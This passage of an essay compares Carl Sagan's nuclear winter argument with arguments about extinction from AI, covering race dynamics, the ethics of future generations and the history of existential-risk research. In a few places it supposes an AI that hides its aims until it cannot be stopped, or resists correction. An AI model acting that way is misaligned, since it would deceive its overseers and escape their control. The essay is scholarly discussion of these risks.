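The theory had a clearer effect on countries without nuclear weapons. Sagan had pointed out that India, Brazil or Nigeria could collapse even if no bombs fell on them. Thirty years later, Robock and others presented the famine results to diplomats from more than 100 countries at conferences in Norway, Mexico and Austria. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, which none of the nine nuclear states has joined.

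### The AI warnings since 2023

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on extinction from AI. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had helped to invent modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sentence gives no probability, mechanism or remedy, so people with different opinions could easily sign it, and its persuasiveness depended on who had signed.

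Sagan used names in a similar way. He opened his article with warnings from Edward Teller, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Isidor Rabi and Andrei Sakharov, who had all helped to develop nuclear weapons or advised on them, and followed these with more than thirty pages of argument. Teller turned out to be an awkward choice. He had written in 1947 that a future atomic war might endanger the survival of man, but by 1984 he was among those who, as Sagan saw it, wanted to keep an uncertain nuclear winter out of policy. Someone can sincerely fear a technology and still oppose every practical proposal to limit it. The company heads who signed in 2023 have kept building more capable systems.

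Later warnings came closer to Sagan's argument because they proposed action. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) set the clock, a symbolic measure of danger, at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. The statement names AI among the dangers, along with nuclear war, climate change and the misuse of biotechnology, and blames "winner-takes-all" competition between great powers for undermining cooperation on all of them.

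Warnings about AI have the most trouble meeting Sagan's demand for stronger evidence. Critics of nuclear winter could redo the calculations, but AI researchers have no agreed model for calculating the chance of catastrophe from a system's abilities. Hubinger's and Irving's estimates differ by a factor of five or less, a smaller gap than between some smoke estimates, but nobody can say which measurement would resolve the disagreement.

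Experiments on present AI systems test part of the causal chain on a small scale, as the Kuwaiti oil fires did for nuclear winter. Anyone who gives a date for dangerous AI takes the same risk Sagan took with his forecast about the fires, that one failed prediction will discredit the whole theory.

The problem of the single experiment carries over better to AI. If a system were capable enough to stop people from correcting it, they would have no second attempt. Developers can at least test every weaker system first, whereas nobody could fight a smaller nuclear war as a test. Those tests are reassuring only to the extent that a system that cannot escape control behaves like one that can.

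### A race that nobody can win

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute apply something like Sagan's fifth step to AI. They argue that if any company or country builds superhuman AI with methods like current ones, everyone will die, including the builders and their fellow citizens. On this view, the winner of the race gains nothing, just as Sagan's attacker gained nothing by striking first. As in Sagan's argument, bystanders would share this fate, including countries with no AI industry.

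The two arguments differ in what the people taking the risk expect to gain. A Soviet or American leader could expect to gain little from a nuclear attack even if it did not disrupt the climate, so a modest chance of nuclear winter was one more reason not to launch an attack that already looked foolish. AI developers have more reason to take their risk, because they expect new medicines, great wealth and perhaps military superiority, and many of them think they can keep their systems under control.

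The odds then matter a great deal. Suppose two countries are developing superintelligence, each expects the other to carry on, and each believes it has a 20% chance of killing everyone, whoever builds it. A country that stops alone barely reduces that risk and gives its rival the gains in the other 80% of cases. Both countries may therefore continue, though both would prefer that neither did. The reason to race disappears only when disaster is nearly certain, because then even the winner has almost no chance of benefiting. The certainty in Yudkowsky and Soares's title is therefore important to their argument, and someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% can't simply adopt their conclusion. A 10% or 20% risk is a strong reason for the racers to reach an agreement, but a much weaker reason for one of them to stop alone.

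Sagan's attacker was in a different position, since a leader who had no reason to expect an attack lost nothing by waiting. Even one who did expect an attack would gain little by striking first if the smoke from his own strike would starve his country. But Wohlstetter's first objection applies fully to AI, because a government that believes in the danger will hold back while one that does not will press on. The prediction of nuclear winter depended on atmospheric physics that Soviet scientists could and did check for themselves. Chinese and American scientists can also check each other's experiments on AI, but they have less to agree on.

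An AI agreement would need a threshold too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2025 proposal, would limit the computing power used in training and verify the limits by tracking AI chips. Inspectors can count large stocks of chips, as they can warheads, but it is harder to see what a chip is calculating, as it is with the target stored in Sagan's missile. The amount of smoke needed to darken the sky is about the same as it was in 1983, but a computing limit that is safe this year might not be safe in five years, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power.

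### Nuclear war or nuclear winter?

In *Today's AI Threat*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in February 2024, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack accept the nuclear comparison but question which part of it fits AI. They argue that the 2023 statement encourages people to imagine AI as a sudden blow, like a missile attack, and that this repeats the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. In their view, AI is better understood as a disruption of global systems whose effects spread in complex and uncertain ways, as in a nuclear winter. They point to harms that have already begun, such as AI-generated disinformation, political polarisation and the loss of a shared sense of what is real.

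The comparison has some merit. In Xia's simulations, famine threatens far more people than the explosions do, so a planner who looked only at the explosions would miss the larger danger. Similarly, someone who watches only for a machine uprising might miss harm that AI causes through elections, labour markets or supply chains.

But nuclear winter is an odd comparison for anyone who wants to calm talk of extinction, because the cold and darkness, more than the explosions, led Ehrlich, Sagan and their colleagues to say that human extinction could not be excluded. The damage would also follow from a single decision to go to war, whereas disinformation builds up over years and people can respond as it does. In that respect, disinformation is more like ordinary climate change.

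Those who fear a sudden loss of control would probably answer that neither comparison captures the main danger. Soot has no aims and does not adapt to countermeasures, whereas the AI in the extinction argument would have a reason to seem harmless until people could no longer stop it. On this view the gradual harms are real, but a society that managed all of them could still lose control of a more capable system within days. The podcaster Liron Shapira has made a similar complaint about the Doomsday Clock, asking why the people who set it do not treat rogue AI as the most urgent and irreversible threat. He cites the *Bulletin*'s then chief executive, who said in 2024 that the organisation was "not yet convinced that it's existential".

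The two sides would spend money differently. If AI harms spread like a nuclear winter, it makes sense to strengthen the systems that must absorb them, such as courts, newsrooms and power grids, just as stored food would save lives after a war. If control of AI could vanish suddenly, such preparations would help little afterwards, and only limits set in advance would help. A government unsure which side is right could do both, but the limits would cost far more and, like Sagan's cuts, would work only if its rivals accepted them too.

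## The value of the people who would never be born

How much a government should give up to avoid a small risk of extinction depends on how much worse extinction would be than a war that left survivors. Sagan noted in *Foreign Affairs* that some people saw little difference. A nuclear war might kill several hundred million people, and extinction in 1983 would have killed about ten times as many. Sagan thought this comparison left out most of the loss because it ignored everyone who would never be born.

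### Sagan's 500 trillion

To put a number on that loss, Sagan supposed that the population stays constant and that people live for about 100 years. He took ten million years as the typical lifetime of a successful species, which leaves room for 100,000 such lives in succession. His total implies about 5 billion people alive at a time:

5 billion × (10,000,000 ÷ 100) = 500 trillion people

This is a million times the toll of a war that kills 500 million.

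The inputs are rough. Mammal species typically last closer to one million years, and using that figure would cut the total to 50 trillion and the ratio to 100,000. But the ratio is so large that a tenfold error hardly affects the conclusion.

Anyone who accepts Sagan's sum also has to take very small risks of extinction seriously. Oman put the odds of extinction after the largest nuclear winter at between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000, which gives an expected loss of 5 to 50 billion future lives. Even the lower figure is close to the 5.3 billion people who would be left without food in Xia's worst case.

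He introduced the number with the words "If we are required to calibrate extinction in numerical terms", and also listed other losses, including culture, science and the efforts of all the ancestors who had worked for their descendants.

### Schell's second death

The journalist Jonathan Schell had already argued in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) that extinction was a separate kind of loss, without estimating how many people would never be born. He imagined two catastrophes. In one, a nuclear war kills billions, but a few million people survive and may one day repopulate the Earth. In the other, a substance sterilises everyone but does no other harm, so humanity ends without anyone dying early. Schell called the loss of all future generations a "second death". Extinction by nuclear war would combine this loss with billions of ordinary deaths, while the sterilisation case lets the reader consider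 it alone.

Schell accepted that a nuclear war might well not cause extinction. But he thought the stakes were infinite, and "a fraction of infinity is still infinity", so people should act as though they knew that a war would end the species. If every risk of extinction is infinitely bad, however, a risk of one in a million is as bad as a risk of one in two, and nobody has a reason to prefer the safer policy. This would apply even to disarmament, which carries some risk because a crisis could set off a race to rearm. Sagan treated the stakes as finite, which avoids the problem because halving the risk then halves the expected loss.

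Schell had a better reason for refusing to measure the worth of humanity. We judge things by whether they are useful, just or beautiful, but these standards presuppose people who have needs and can judge, so they cannot be applied to humanity as a whole. Man, he wrote, is "the measurer, and is himself measureless". This is a good argument against sacrificing the species for an ideology, since the ideology would be worth nothing without people. It also counts against Sagan's arithmetic, but it does not support the claim about infinity, because having no measure is different from having an infinite one.

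Schell also feared what governments might do in the name of survival. During the détente of the 1970s, he wrote, the Soviet authorities called their critics "wreckers of detente", and President Nixon presented his abuses of the Constitution as minor compared with peace. Schell held that nothing could justify extinction, but that preventing it did not justify crimes either. That rule is hard to defend if the stakes are infinite, because preventing extinction would then outweigh any crime.

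### Parfit's three outcomes

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between 99% and 100% was "very much greater". In 1984 the last 1% would have been fewer than 50 million people, compared with more than 4.5 billion for the first 99%, so he clearly was not basing this judgement on the number of deaths.

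He was thinking of the time humanity has left. The Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a single day, everything so far would have taken less than a second.

The comparison works only if the survivors of the 99% war would probably recover. Suppose they either rebuild civilisation or eventually die out. If their chance of rebuilding is 90%, the war destroys 10% of the expected future, and killing the survivors as well destroys the other 90%. If their chance is only 30%, the war has already destroyed 70%, and most people are right about which difference is greater. The break-even point is about 50%. Parfit did not estimate the chance of recovery, but Bostrom later supplied the missing premise by claiming that recovery is the natural expectation.

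Parfit pointed out that two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the loss of the happiness that future people would have had. Others care little about the sum of happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, and they would expect the highest achievements to lie in future centuries. This second group's view does not depend on Sagan's multiplication, because they might mind extinction almost as much if it prevented 5 trillion lives as if it prevented 500 trillion.

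### What the arguments assume

All three writers assumed that humanity could have a very long future, that a war with survivors would leave most of that future intact, and that it matters whether future people exist. Sagan's calculation also depends on the assumption that the loss grows in proportion to the number of people never born.

The assumption of a long future is also open to doubt. If humanity faced a constant 1% risk of extinction every century, its expected future would be about 100 centuries. At 5 billion people a century, that is 500 billion people, and Sagan's ratio falls from a million to a thousand. The philosopher David Thorstad has raised this objection to recent versions of the argument. People who think the world will always be very dangerous should place less value on averting any one danger, because another is likely to follow. The usual reply is that the risk will fall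 sharply once humanity gets through a dangerous period, as Sagan assumed in 1963 about technical civilisations. The value of the future thus depends on how long a technical civilisation lasts, which is also the unknown L in the Drake equation.

### Can the unborn lose anything?

The assumption that it matters whether future people exist has attracted the most philosophical criticism. Critics object that people who never exist are not deprived of anything. Schell raised this objection himself and conceded that "there cannot be loss when there is no loser". He replied by considering survival instead of extinction. If we let future people be born, they will exist and can be glad of it. Life is peculiar, he wrote, in that "its receipt can be welcomed, its denial cannot be mourned".

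The objection offered a defence of nuclear deterrence during the Cold War. McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, argued that the United States would do better to give up its nuclear weapons than to continue its existing policy of deterrence, even at some risk of Soviet domination, largely because a nuclear war could prevent future generations from existing. A supporter of deterrence could answer that future people would suffer under Soviet rule, whereas people who were never born would suffer nothing, so concern for our descendants favours risking war.

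McMahan replied with Parfit's non-identity problem. Soviet domination would change whom people met and married and when they had children, so after a few generations everyone alive would be someone who would not otherwise have been born. If these people's lives were still worth living, they could not say that Soviet rule had made them worse off, since without it they would not exist. So our reason for sparing future people a tyranny cannot be that it would harm those particular individuals. *The Further Future* makes the same point with an energy policy that raises living standards for two centuries and then causes a catastrophe. The thousands it kills and injures would never have been born under the safer policy.

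The reason must then be impersonal, McMahan argued, and from an impersonal point of view the existence of future generations matters more than their freedom from Soviet rule. *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* (Adams 1989) quotes Parfit's summary of his book, that our reasons for acting should become more impersonal in various ways. But McMahan's conclusion does not quite follow. You could think that if a given number of people are going to exist, it is better that they live well, without thinking it is better that they exist. You would then object to Soviet tyranny over future generations but be neutral about extinction.

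His stronger argument starts from the view, shared by almost everyone, that it would be wrong to create a child whose life would be so full of suffering that it was worse than no life. If the badness of a life is a reason against creating it, it seems that the goodness of a life should be a reason in favour. Many philosophers resist this step because the suffering child would exist and have a complaint, while the happy child who is never conceived has none. Parfit thought it defensible either to accept or to deny that we benefit people by causing them to exist, and the question remains open.

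People who place no value on those who would never be born still have reasons to fear extinction. McMahan noted that our own lives would be poorer if we expected to be the last generation, since many of our projects rely on others to continue them. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* lists several more reasons, including the billions of present lives that a catastrophe would cut short and our debt to earlier generations. On that debt, both it and Schell quote Edmund Burke's description of society as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn.

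A further reason to avoid extinction is that we may be the only intelligent life in the universe. The strength of this reason depends on whether the silent sky means that nobody else is there. If Sagan's million civilisations exist, human extinction would remove one of them, but if the Galaxy is otherwise empty, our extinction would leave nobody in it to appreciate anything. Schell distrusted this kind of thinking because, he argued, anyone who imagines an alien or a god judging our loss is tacitly imagining a survivor.

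### Should numbers multiply the stakes?

Even if it is good that future people exist, a million times as many people might not be a million times as good. For example, ten billion people with excellent lives, each worth 100 units of well-being, have a total of 1,000 billion units. Two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at one unit each, have a total of 2,000 billion. If only the total counts, the second world is better. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and most people who consider it want to avoid it.

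Judging outcomes by average wellbeing instead of total wellbeing avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but creates other problems. As Parfit noted, a history in which Adam and Eve live superbly and have no children would then be better than one in which millions of people live almost as well. Under the average view, extinction is bad only if future lives would be better on average than lives so far.

A more appealing proposal is that the value of extra people has an upper limit in any one period, and that a world of several billion has practically reached it. Sagan's sum, which adds up a steady population over time, would be largely unaffected, because every century without people would still be a great loss. But filling a thousand planets at once would add very little to the value of the century in which it happened.

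Parfit looked for a theory that would solve all these problems, which he called Theory X, and admitted that he had not found it. His judgement about the three outcomes does not need Theory X, because his two groups reach it for different reasons. But a claim that extinction is exactly a million times worse than a war would require such a theory, because the ratio depends on how much the number of people matters.

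### From ten million years to the stars

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* performed a similar multiplication on a far larger future. He assumed that our descendants could settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, with about 10¹³ stars. Ten billion people around each star would make 10²³ people alive at a time. If computers powered by the stars ran simulated human minds instead, they could support about 10³⁸ lives every century. His 2013 paper gives estimates for the whole future, which appear below as numbers of 100-year lives:

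| Estimate | What it assumes | Future lives |
|---|---|---|
| Sagan, 1983 | 5 billion people at a time on Earth for ten million years | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Bostrom, 2013, Earth only | 1 billion people at a time on Earth for a billion years | 10¹⁶ |
| Bostrom, 2013, space settlement | Biological humans throughout the reachable universe | 10³² |
| Bostrom, 2013, digital minds | Minds that run on computers throughout the reachable universe | 10⁵² |

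Bostrom's estimate for the Earth is only 20 times Sagan's, which assumed only that people would go on living as they do now. The larger estimates depend on technology that does not exist, and on a transhumanist and techno-utopian outlook that *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) associates with the beginnings of existential risk studies in the 2000s.

Schell dismissed the hope that spaceships could save the species, because people would take their knowledge of nuclear weapons with them. This is a fair objection, but it would be hard for one war to reach every settlement if they were light years apart. The objection is stronger for AI, because a hostile system could cross the same distances as its makers.

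The larger numbers also shifted the argument from war to the pace of progress. Bostrom argued that utilitarians should put safety ahead of speed, even though every second of delay in settling the supercluster means the loss of a vast number of potential lives. The stars will last for billions of years, so for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. This favours developing AI slowly if that makes it safer. He acknowledged that the conclusion changes if only people who already exist count, because they might die before the benefits arrived.

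With numbers this large, tiny probabilities can outweigh everything else. If you give the estimate of 10⁵² lives a 1% chance of being right, the expected number is 10⁵⁰. Lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰ would then be worth ten billion lives, more than everyone now alive. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, so the argument could justify almost any project that someone claimed might help. Schell's infinity had a similar defect. A sensible reply is to use the argument only for risks large enough to estimate, though the arithmetic does not require this.

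Hear This Idea describes a more modest estimate by the philosopher Nick Beckstead. He gives humanity at least a 1% chance of lasting a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance of lasting 100 trillion. The expected future is therefore at least 1% × 1% × 100 trillion, or ten billion years. The calculation allows a 99% chance that humanity does not last even a billion years, so nearly all of the total comes from a rare success, as with Sagan's average lifetime for civilisations.

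Ord's *The Precipice* also describes a future among the stars, but its argument depends less on adding up the value of future lives. Ord argues that concern for the present, the past, the character of our civilisation and our possible uniqueness in the universe also supports protecting humanity. Someone who rejects that calculation can still accept much of his case.

Digital minds raise a difficulty that Sagan did not face. An AI system that killed everyone might go on to create 10⁵² minds of its own, and if their lives were good, a strict utilitarian would have to count them. To call that outcome a catastrophe on the scale shown in the table, one has to argue that such minds would feel nothing, live badly or lack something else of value. Otherwise the loss is the death of everyone alive and the end of the human line, which is terrible but does not amount to 10⁵² missing lives.

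### The same stakes at different odds

None of these calculations makes extinction by AI any more likely. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century from AI that does not share human values at about one in ten, a hundred times his figure for nuclear war. Since the same future is at stake in both cases, the difference comes entirely from his beliefs about weapons, climate and machines. The number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster is no reason for someone who doubts that AI systems will acquire dangerous goals to change their mind.

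The value of future generations matters to the case for preventing extinction mainly when the probability of extinction is small. If the chance of extinction by AI were one in a million, the expected number of deaths among the 8.3 billion people now alive would be about 8,300, and the case for drastic action would have to rest on future generations. At Hubinger's estimate of 10%, the expected number would be 830 million, more than the death toll of the wars with which Sagan began his argument. If that estimate is right, even someone who thinks that people who are never born lose nothing would have ample reason to prevent extinction.

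## How the ideas were passed on, and what was left out

Sagan estimated the number of future people twenty years before Bostrom did, and von Hoerner described irreversible stagnation thirty years before Bostrom listed something like it among the existential risks. That doesn't show that Bostrom took anything from them. But the people who wrote about machines and extinction between 1986 and 2014 left quite a few citations and recollections that do show where an idea came from.

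### From Drexler to Bostrom

The trail starts with nanotechnology rather than AI. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people would eventually build machines the size of bacteria that could arrange atoms and copy themselves. He expected these machines to cure diseases and make almost everything cheap, but he also asked what would happen if some of them escaped. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes his warning that artificial plants could crowd out real ones, and that artificial bacteria could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

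Drexler's replicators have much in common with the machines of the AI extinction argument. They consume whatever they need, people cannot stop them once there are enough of them, and they kill as a side effect. But replicators need no intelligence, so the danger they pose does not depend on premise 1 or on any claim about goals. Drexler remarked that replicators able to wipe out life might be less inspiring than crabgrass, and twelve years later Hanson used crabgrass to show that life can spread without a purpose. Hanson may have taken the example from Drexler, whose book his circle knew well, or he may have thought of it independently.

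Drexler was also linked to the SETI meetings through Minsky, who took part in the Byurakan conference, wrote the foreword to *Engines of Creation* and later supervised Drexler's doctorate. In the late 1980s Drexler started the Foresight Institute to help society prepare for nanotechnology. Joy spoke at its first nanotechnology conference in 1989, and Bostrom presented an early version of his 2002 paper at one of its gatherings in April 2001.

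Hans Moravec, whose *Mind Children* (1988) contains the story of the intelligent message from space, also wrote about machines that replace people. In *Robot* (1999), he compared them to the northern mammals that entered South America when the Panama isthmus rose. These mammals' bodies worked slightly better than those of the southern marsupials, and within a few thousand years they had displaced almost all the marsupials. He argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. He thought taxes on the robots might support people for a long time, perhaps in great comfort.

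Moravec reached the same conclusion as premise 5 by a different route. In the AI extinction argument, one system with the wrong goal is enough, but in his version the harm comes from competition, and no particular robot has to have a harmful goal. A company that looked after people at its own expense would lose business to one that did not. He regarded the robots as humanity's descendants and was not much troubled by the prospect.

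These ideas came together on the internet. Beard and Torres describe how the internet helped transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, form a community in the late 1980s and 1990s. One of the community's liveliest forums was the Extropians' mailing list, where Hanson discussed in 1996 whether AI might be the Great Filter. Yudkowsky and Bostrom posted there too. Bostrom's 2002 paper cites an article by Hanson on uploaded minds from the group's magazine, *Extropy*, and a debate about the "singularity" from its online edition.

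The philosopher John Leslie gave the subject its first full academic treatment, *The End of the World* (1996). He surveyed the ways in which humanity might die out and put the risk at 30% or more. He also defended the doomsday argument, which he credited to the physicist Brandon Carter. It rests on the assumption that there is nothing special about your place in the sequence of all human births. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. If Sagan's 500 trillion are still to come, you are among the first 0.02% of humanity, which would be a remarkable coincidence, whereas your place is ordinary if humanity dies out soon. Being born so early in the sequence is therefore some evidence that the future will be short. Bostrom doubted that the argument applies to our situation, but he called Leslie's book excellent and took several facts about nuclear weapons and mass extinctions from it.

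### Joy's use of Sagan

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought these writers to a mass audience in *Wired* in April 2000. His essay explains where he got each idea. In the autumn of 1998 he met Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar, and Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book on intelligent machines. Around the same time he found Moravec's *Robot*. The next summer a physicist told him that molecular-scale electronics had become practical, and he went back to *Engines of Creation*, which he had first read in the 1980s.

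Joy then quoted Sagan. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), Sagan imagined that on many worlds life might lead to intelligence and intelligence to technology. Some civilisations would then place limits on what they may do and get safely through what he called "the time of perils", while others would perish. Sagan had assumed much the same in his 1963 estimate of L. Joy applied the idea to genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and wrote that he was only now realising how deep Sagan's insight was. His quotation documents that the idea passed from SETI to the debate about AI. The phrase has lasted, and it appears in the title of *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils*, in which Thorstad objects to the value that longtermists put on the future.

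Joy borrowed Sagan's picture of the danger but gave it different causes. Sagan's civilisations endanger themselves with devices that only governments could build. Joy thought the new technologies would put mass destruction within reach of small groups, because using them would take knowledge but no rare materials or large plants. He also thought the weapons could reproduce, writing that a bomb blows up only once, "but one bot can become many".

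### What Bostrom took

Bostrom thanks Joy, Leslie and Hanson in his 2002 paper. He ranks eleven ways in which intelligent life on Earth could come to a sudden end, roughly in order of probability. He puts deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, citing Drexler, and nuclear war second. Third is the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off, and fourth is "badly programmed superintelligence". For more on superintelligence, he refers readers to Yudkowsky's 2001 manuscript *Friendly AI*.

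The paper also discusses the absence of aliens at some length. On this subject Bostrom cites Hanson's essay on the Great Filter, David Brin's 1983 survey of the controversy, *The 'Great Silence'*, and Tipler's work. He does not mention Drake, Sagan, Shklovsky or von Hoerner, who wanted to find aliens and discussed how they might have survived. So the SETI debate reached the new field mainly as an argument about probability, without the earlier discussion of how a civilisation survives its crises.

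Two later works expanded the paragraph on superintelligence into a chapter and then a book. Yudkowsky wrote the chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković. Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014.

### What the reference lists show

The table covers six Cold War sources and five influential works, including Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). For Joy's essay, it covers both the text and the notes.

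| Work | Sagan | TTAPS | Shklovsky | Von Hoerner | McCarthy's SETI essay | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy, 2000 | Yes, *Pale Blue Dot* | No | No | No | No | No |
| Bostrom, 2002 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Yudkowsky's chapter, 2008 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
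| *The Precipice*, 2020 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

"Not checked" means the answer is unknown. The two completed rows contain one yes out of twelve answers. The McCarthy in Bostrom's list of 104 entries is T. McCarthy, who wrote about nanotechnology.

Bostrom may have heard of these people. He mentions "the possibility of a nuclear winter" without giving a source, but by 2001 the idea was common knowledge, and authors seldom cite a source for that.

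Bostrom's paper also describes Good's intelligence explosion, without using the term or naming Good. In it, a human mind is copied into a computer and finds ways to make itself smarter, and its smarter successor is even better at designing the next version. In another passage, Bostrom cites a 1993 essay by the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge that quotes Good's argument, so Good influenced the paper at least indirectly.

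People also forget where they read an idea. When Joy reread *Engines of Creation* after more than ten years, he was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers, though he had remembered the hopeful half of the book. He could as easily have remembered a warning and forgotten which book it came from.

Readers can also wrongly infer from a citation that an idea was passed on. Bostrom cites *Mind Children* for its forecasts of computing power and superintelligence, but he does not use Moravec's story of the hostile message, which is in the same book. The only aliens in his list of risks are those our descendants might meet after spreading between galaxies.

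Leaving out a source probably affects an author's readers more than the author. Bostrom may well have known Sagan's work on nuclear winter, but a student who followed up all 104 references would find Drexler, Leslie and Hanson, and could reach Sagan only through them.

### Counting the literature

*The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic map of the field. It drew on a search of OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, which found 3,437 documents containing the phrase "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk".

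The team then grouped the documents by comparing their reference lists, a method called bibliographic coupling. Two documents count as similar if they cite the same works, and a shared reference counts for less if many other documents cite it too. For example, a work cited by 500 documents adds 1/500 to the link between any two of them, while a work cited by only two adds 1/2. This keeps a famous paper from making unrelated documents look similar. About half of the documents had too little in common with the rest, and the team looked through those by hand for anything important. They also discarded groups that used "existential risk" in another sense, such as the danger of an illness to one patient.

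The remaining 1,105 documents fell into ten clusters: foundations, artificial intelligence, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security, risk management, reasoning about risk, and biotechnology. Output grew from around 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. About a quarter of each year's publications concern AI, and slightly fewer concern climate change. Jehn and colleagues found it especially striking that no cluster deals with nuclear war. They contrast this with a study of the United Nations digital library in which nuclear war accounted for 69% of all mentions of threats to human existence.

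The cluster is missing partly because of how the search was done. Bostrom introduced one of the two phrases in 2002, and the other became established in 2008, so the search finds people who have adopted these terms. Sagan could not have used them in 1983, and climate modellers who study nuclear winter mostly do not use them now. For this reason, the count leaves out Jehn's own paper on growing seaweed as food after a nuclear war. The map therefore shows that people who study nuclear war and people who study "existential risk" work largely apart, not that nuclear war is a neglected subject.

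Nuclear winter does appear in one place on the map, the food security cluster. This cluster consists largely of work on how to feed people when something blocks the sunlight, for example with protein from microbes or with leaves that are normally inedible. The researchers mostly mention nuclear war as their motivation. Beard and Torres observe that concerned scientists of the Cold War tended to oppose such preparations, partly because they feared that protection would weaken the case for prevention. Sagan had dismissed shelters as useless, whereas the food researchers favour preparing for the catastrophe he described.

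### Why AI dominates

*The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research* (2024), a preprint by Jehn and colleagues, traced the focus on AI to the origin of the field. In the public discussion of the preprint, an anonymous referee called this claim potentially misleading, arguing that the field goes back further than Bostrom and has more to do with nuclear risk. The 2002 paper had only one paragraph on AI, and the 2008 book only one chapter. In the referee's view, the focus on AI came later, "after studying the topic more".

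This disagreement affects whether the amount of literature on AI extinction is good evidence about the size of the danger. It is poor evidence if the field concentrates on AI because its founders happened to be enthusiastic about thinking machines, but stronger evidence if researchers began with many risks and gradually found AI the most worrying.

The 2002 paper gives each side some support. The referee undercounts its discussions of superintelligence, which Bostrom returns to when he considers futures that go wrong without extinction and again when he recommends policies. But the paper's main subject is nanotechnology, not AI or nuclear war. Nanotechnology heads the list of sudden extinctions, has a second entry for accidents, and is the worked example when Bostrom asks whether a coalition of states might have to use force against a country that refuses controls.

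Nanotechnology, the founders' main worry, has no cluster of its own on the 2025 map. This supports the referee, because it suggests that the founders' interests did not simply fix the field's agenda. It does not show that evidence drove the change, since researchers might also follow fashion or money. The progress of AI since 2012 is the obvious explanation for much of the shift.

Jehn and colleagues kept their explanation in the published version but qualified it. They now say that thinking about global catastrophe began with concern about nuclear war, and that much of the early work under the new name gave major attention to AI. Their marked-up revision also shows a new passage in the introduction, close to the referee's wording, that credits the atomic scientists, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, the British anti-nuclear movement and Isaac Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes*. The passage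 does not mention Sagan, although the referee had wondered whether his warnings about nuclear winter might be among the most influential works in the field.

### Rival histories

Historians of the field disagree about when it began, largely because they mean different things by "it".

Thomas Moynihan's book *X-Risk* (2020) starts in the Enlightenment. Religious apocalypses had always had a meaning and usually an afterlife, and he argues that human extinction became thinkable only when people accepted that the universe would not preserve what they valued. Many early thinkers avoided this conclusion by assuming that nature would produce humans again. Denis Diderot accepted that our species might die out but expected it to evolve again after some millions of years. Von Hoerner's belief that a planet produces about four technical species in succession is a late version of this reassuring idea.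 In this history, the Cold War astronomers are part of a much longer process in which people stopped believing that others would replace them.

Beard and Torres date the field to Bostrom's 2002 paper and divide it into three waves. Transhumanists led the first, having come to fear the technologies they had hoped would bring about a magnificent future. The second wave grew after 2009 with effective altruism, which tries to do the most good with limited resources, and with the view that the long-term future matters most. The third draws on disaster studies and environmental science and is more concerned with how global systems fail. Beard and Torres cover Sagan and nuclear winter in an earlier section on "prehistory".

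This account explains why the new field cared so much about nanotechnology and thinking machines, which a history of nuclear fear cannot explain. The reference lists support it too. But Beard and Torres also say that the first wave largely fell back on the methods of the concerned scientists. It took one hazard at a time and followed a chain of causes to the catastrophe, as the theory of nuclear winter goes from fires to soot to famine. If that is right, the founders of the field inherited their methods from people they seldom cited.

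Beard and Bronson use the Doomsday Clock to trace more than 75 years of activism. Rachel Bronson was then head of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which sets the clock. Their history includes people who would never appear in a list of academic references, such as Martin Luther King, who linked disarmament to racial justice, and the indigenous peoples who lost land to nuclear tests and were made ill by uranium mining. SJ Beard also co-wrote the chapter on the three waves. The two accounts can both be right, because the founders of the academic field are not the same people as those who first campaigned against extinction.

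Beard and Bronson want today's researchers to learn from the activists, which may have made them generous in judging what the activists achieved. They credit the nuclear winter scientists with helping to inspire the Soviet halt to nuclear tests in 1985, and quote Gorbachev telling Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been a major influence. Badash found little effect on policy, and Gorbachev's polite remark at a summit is not enough evidence to settle the question.

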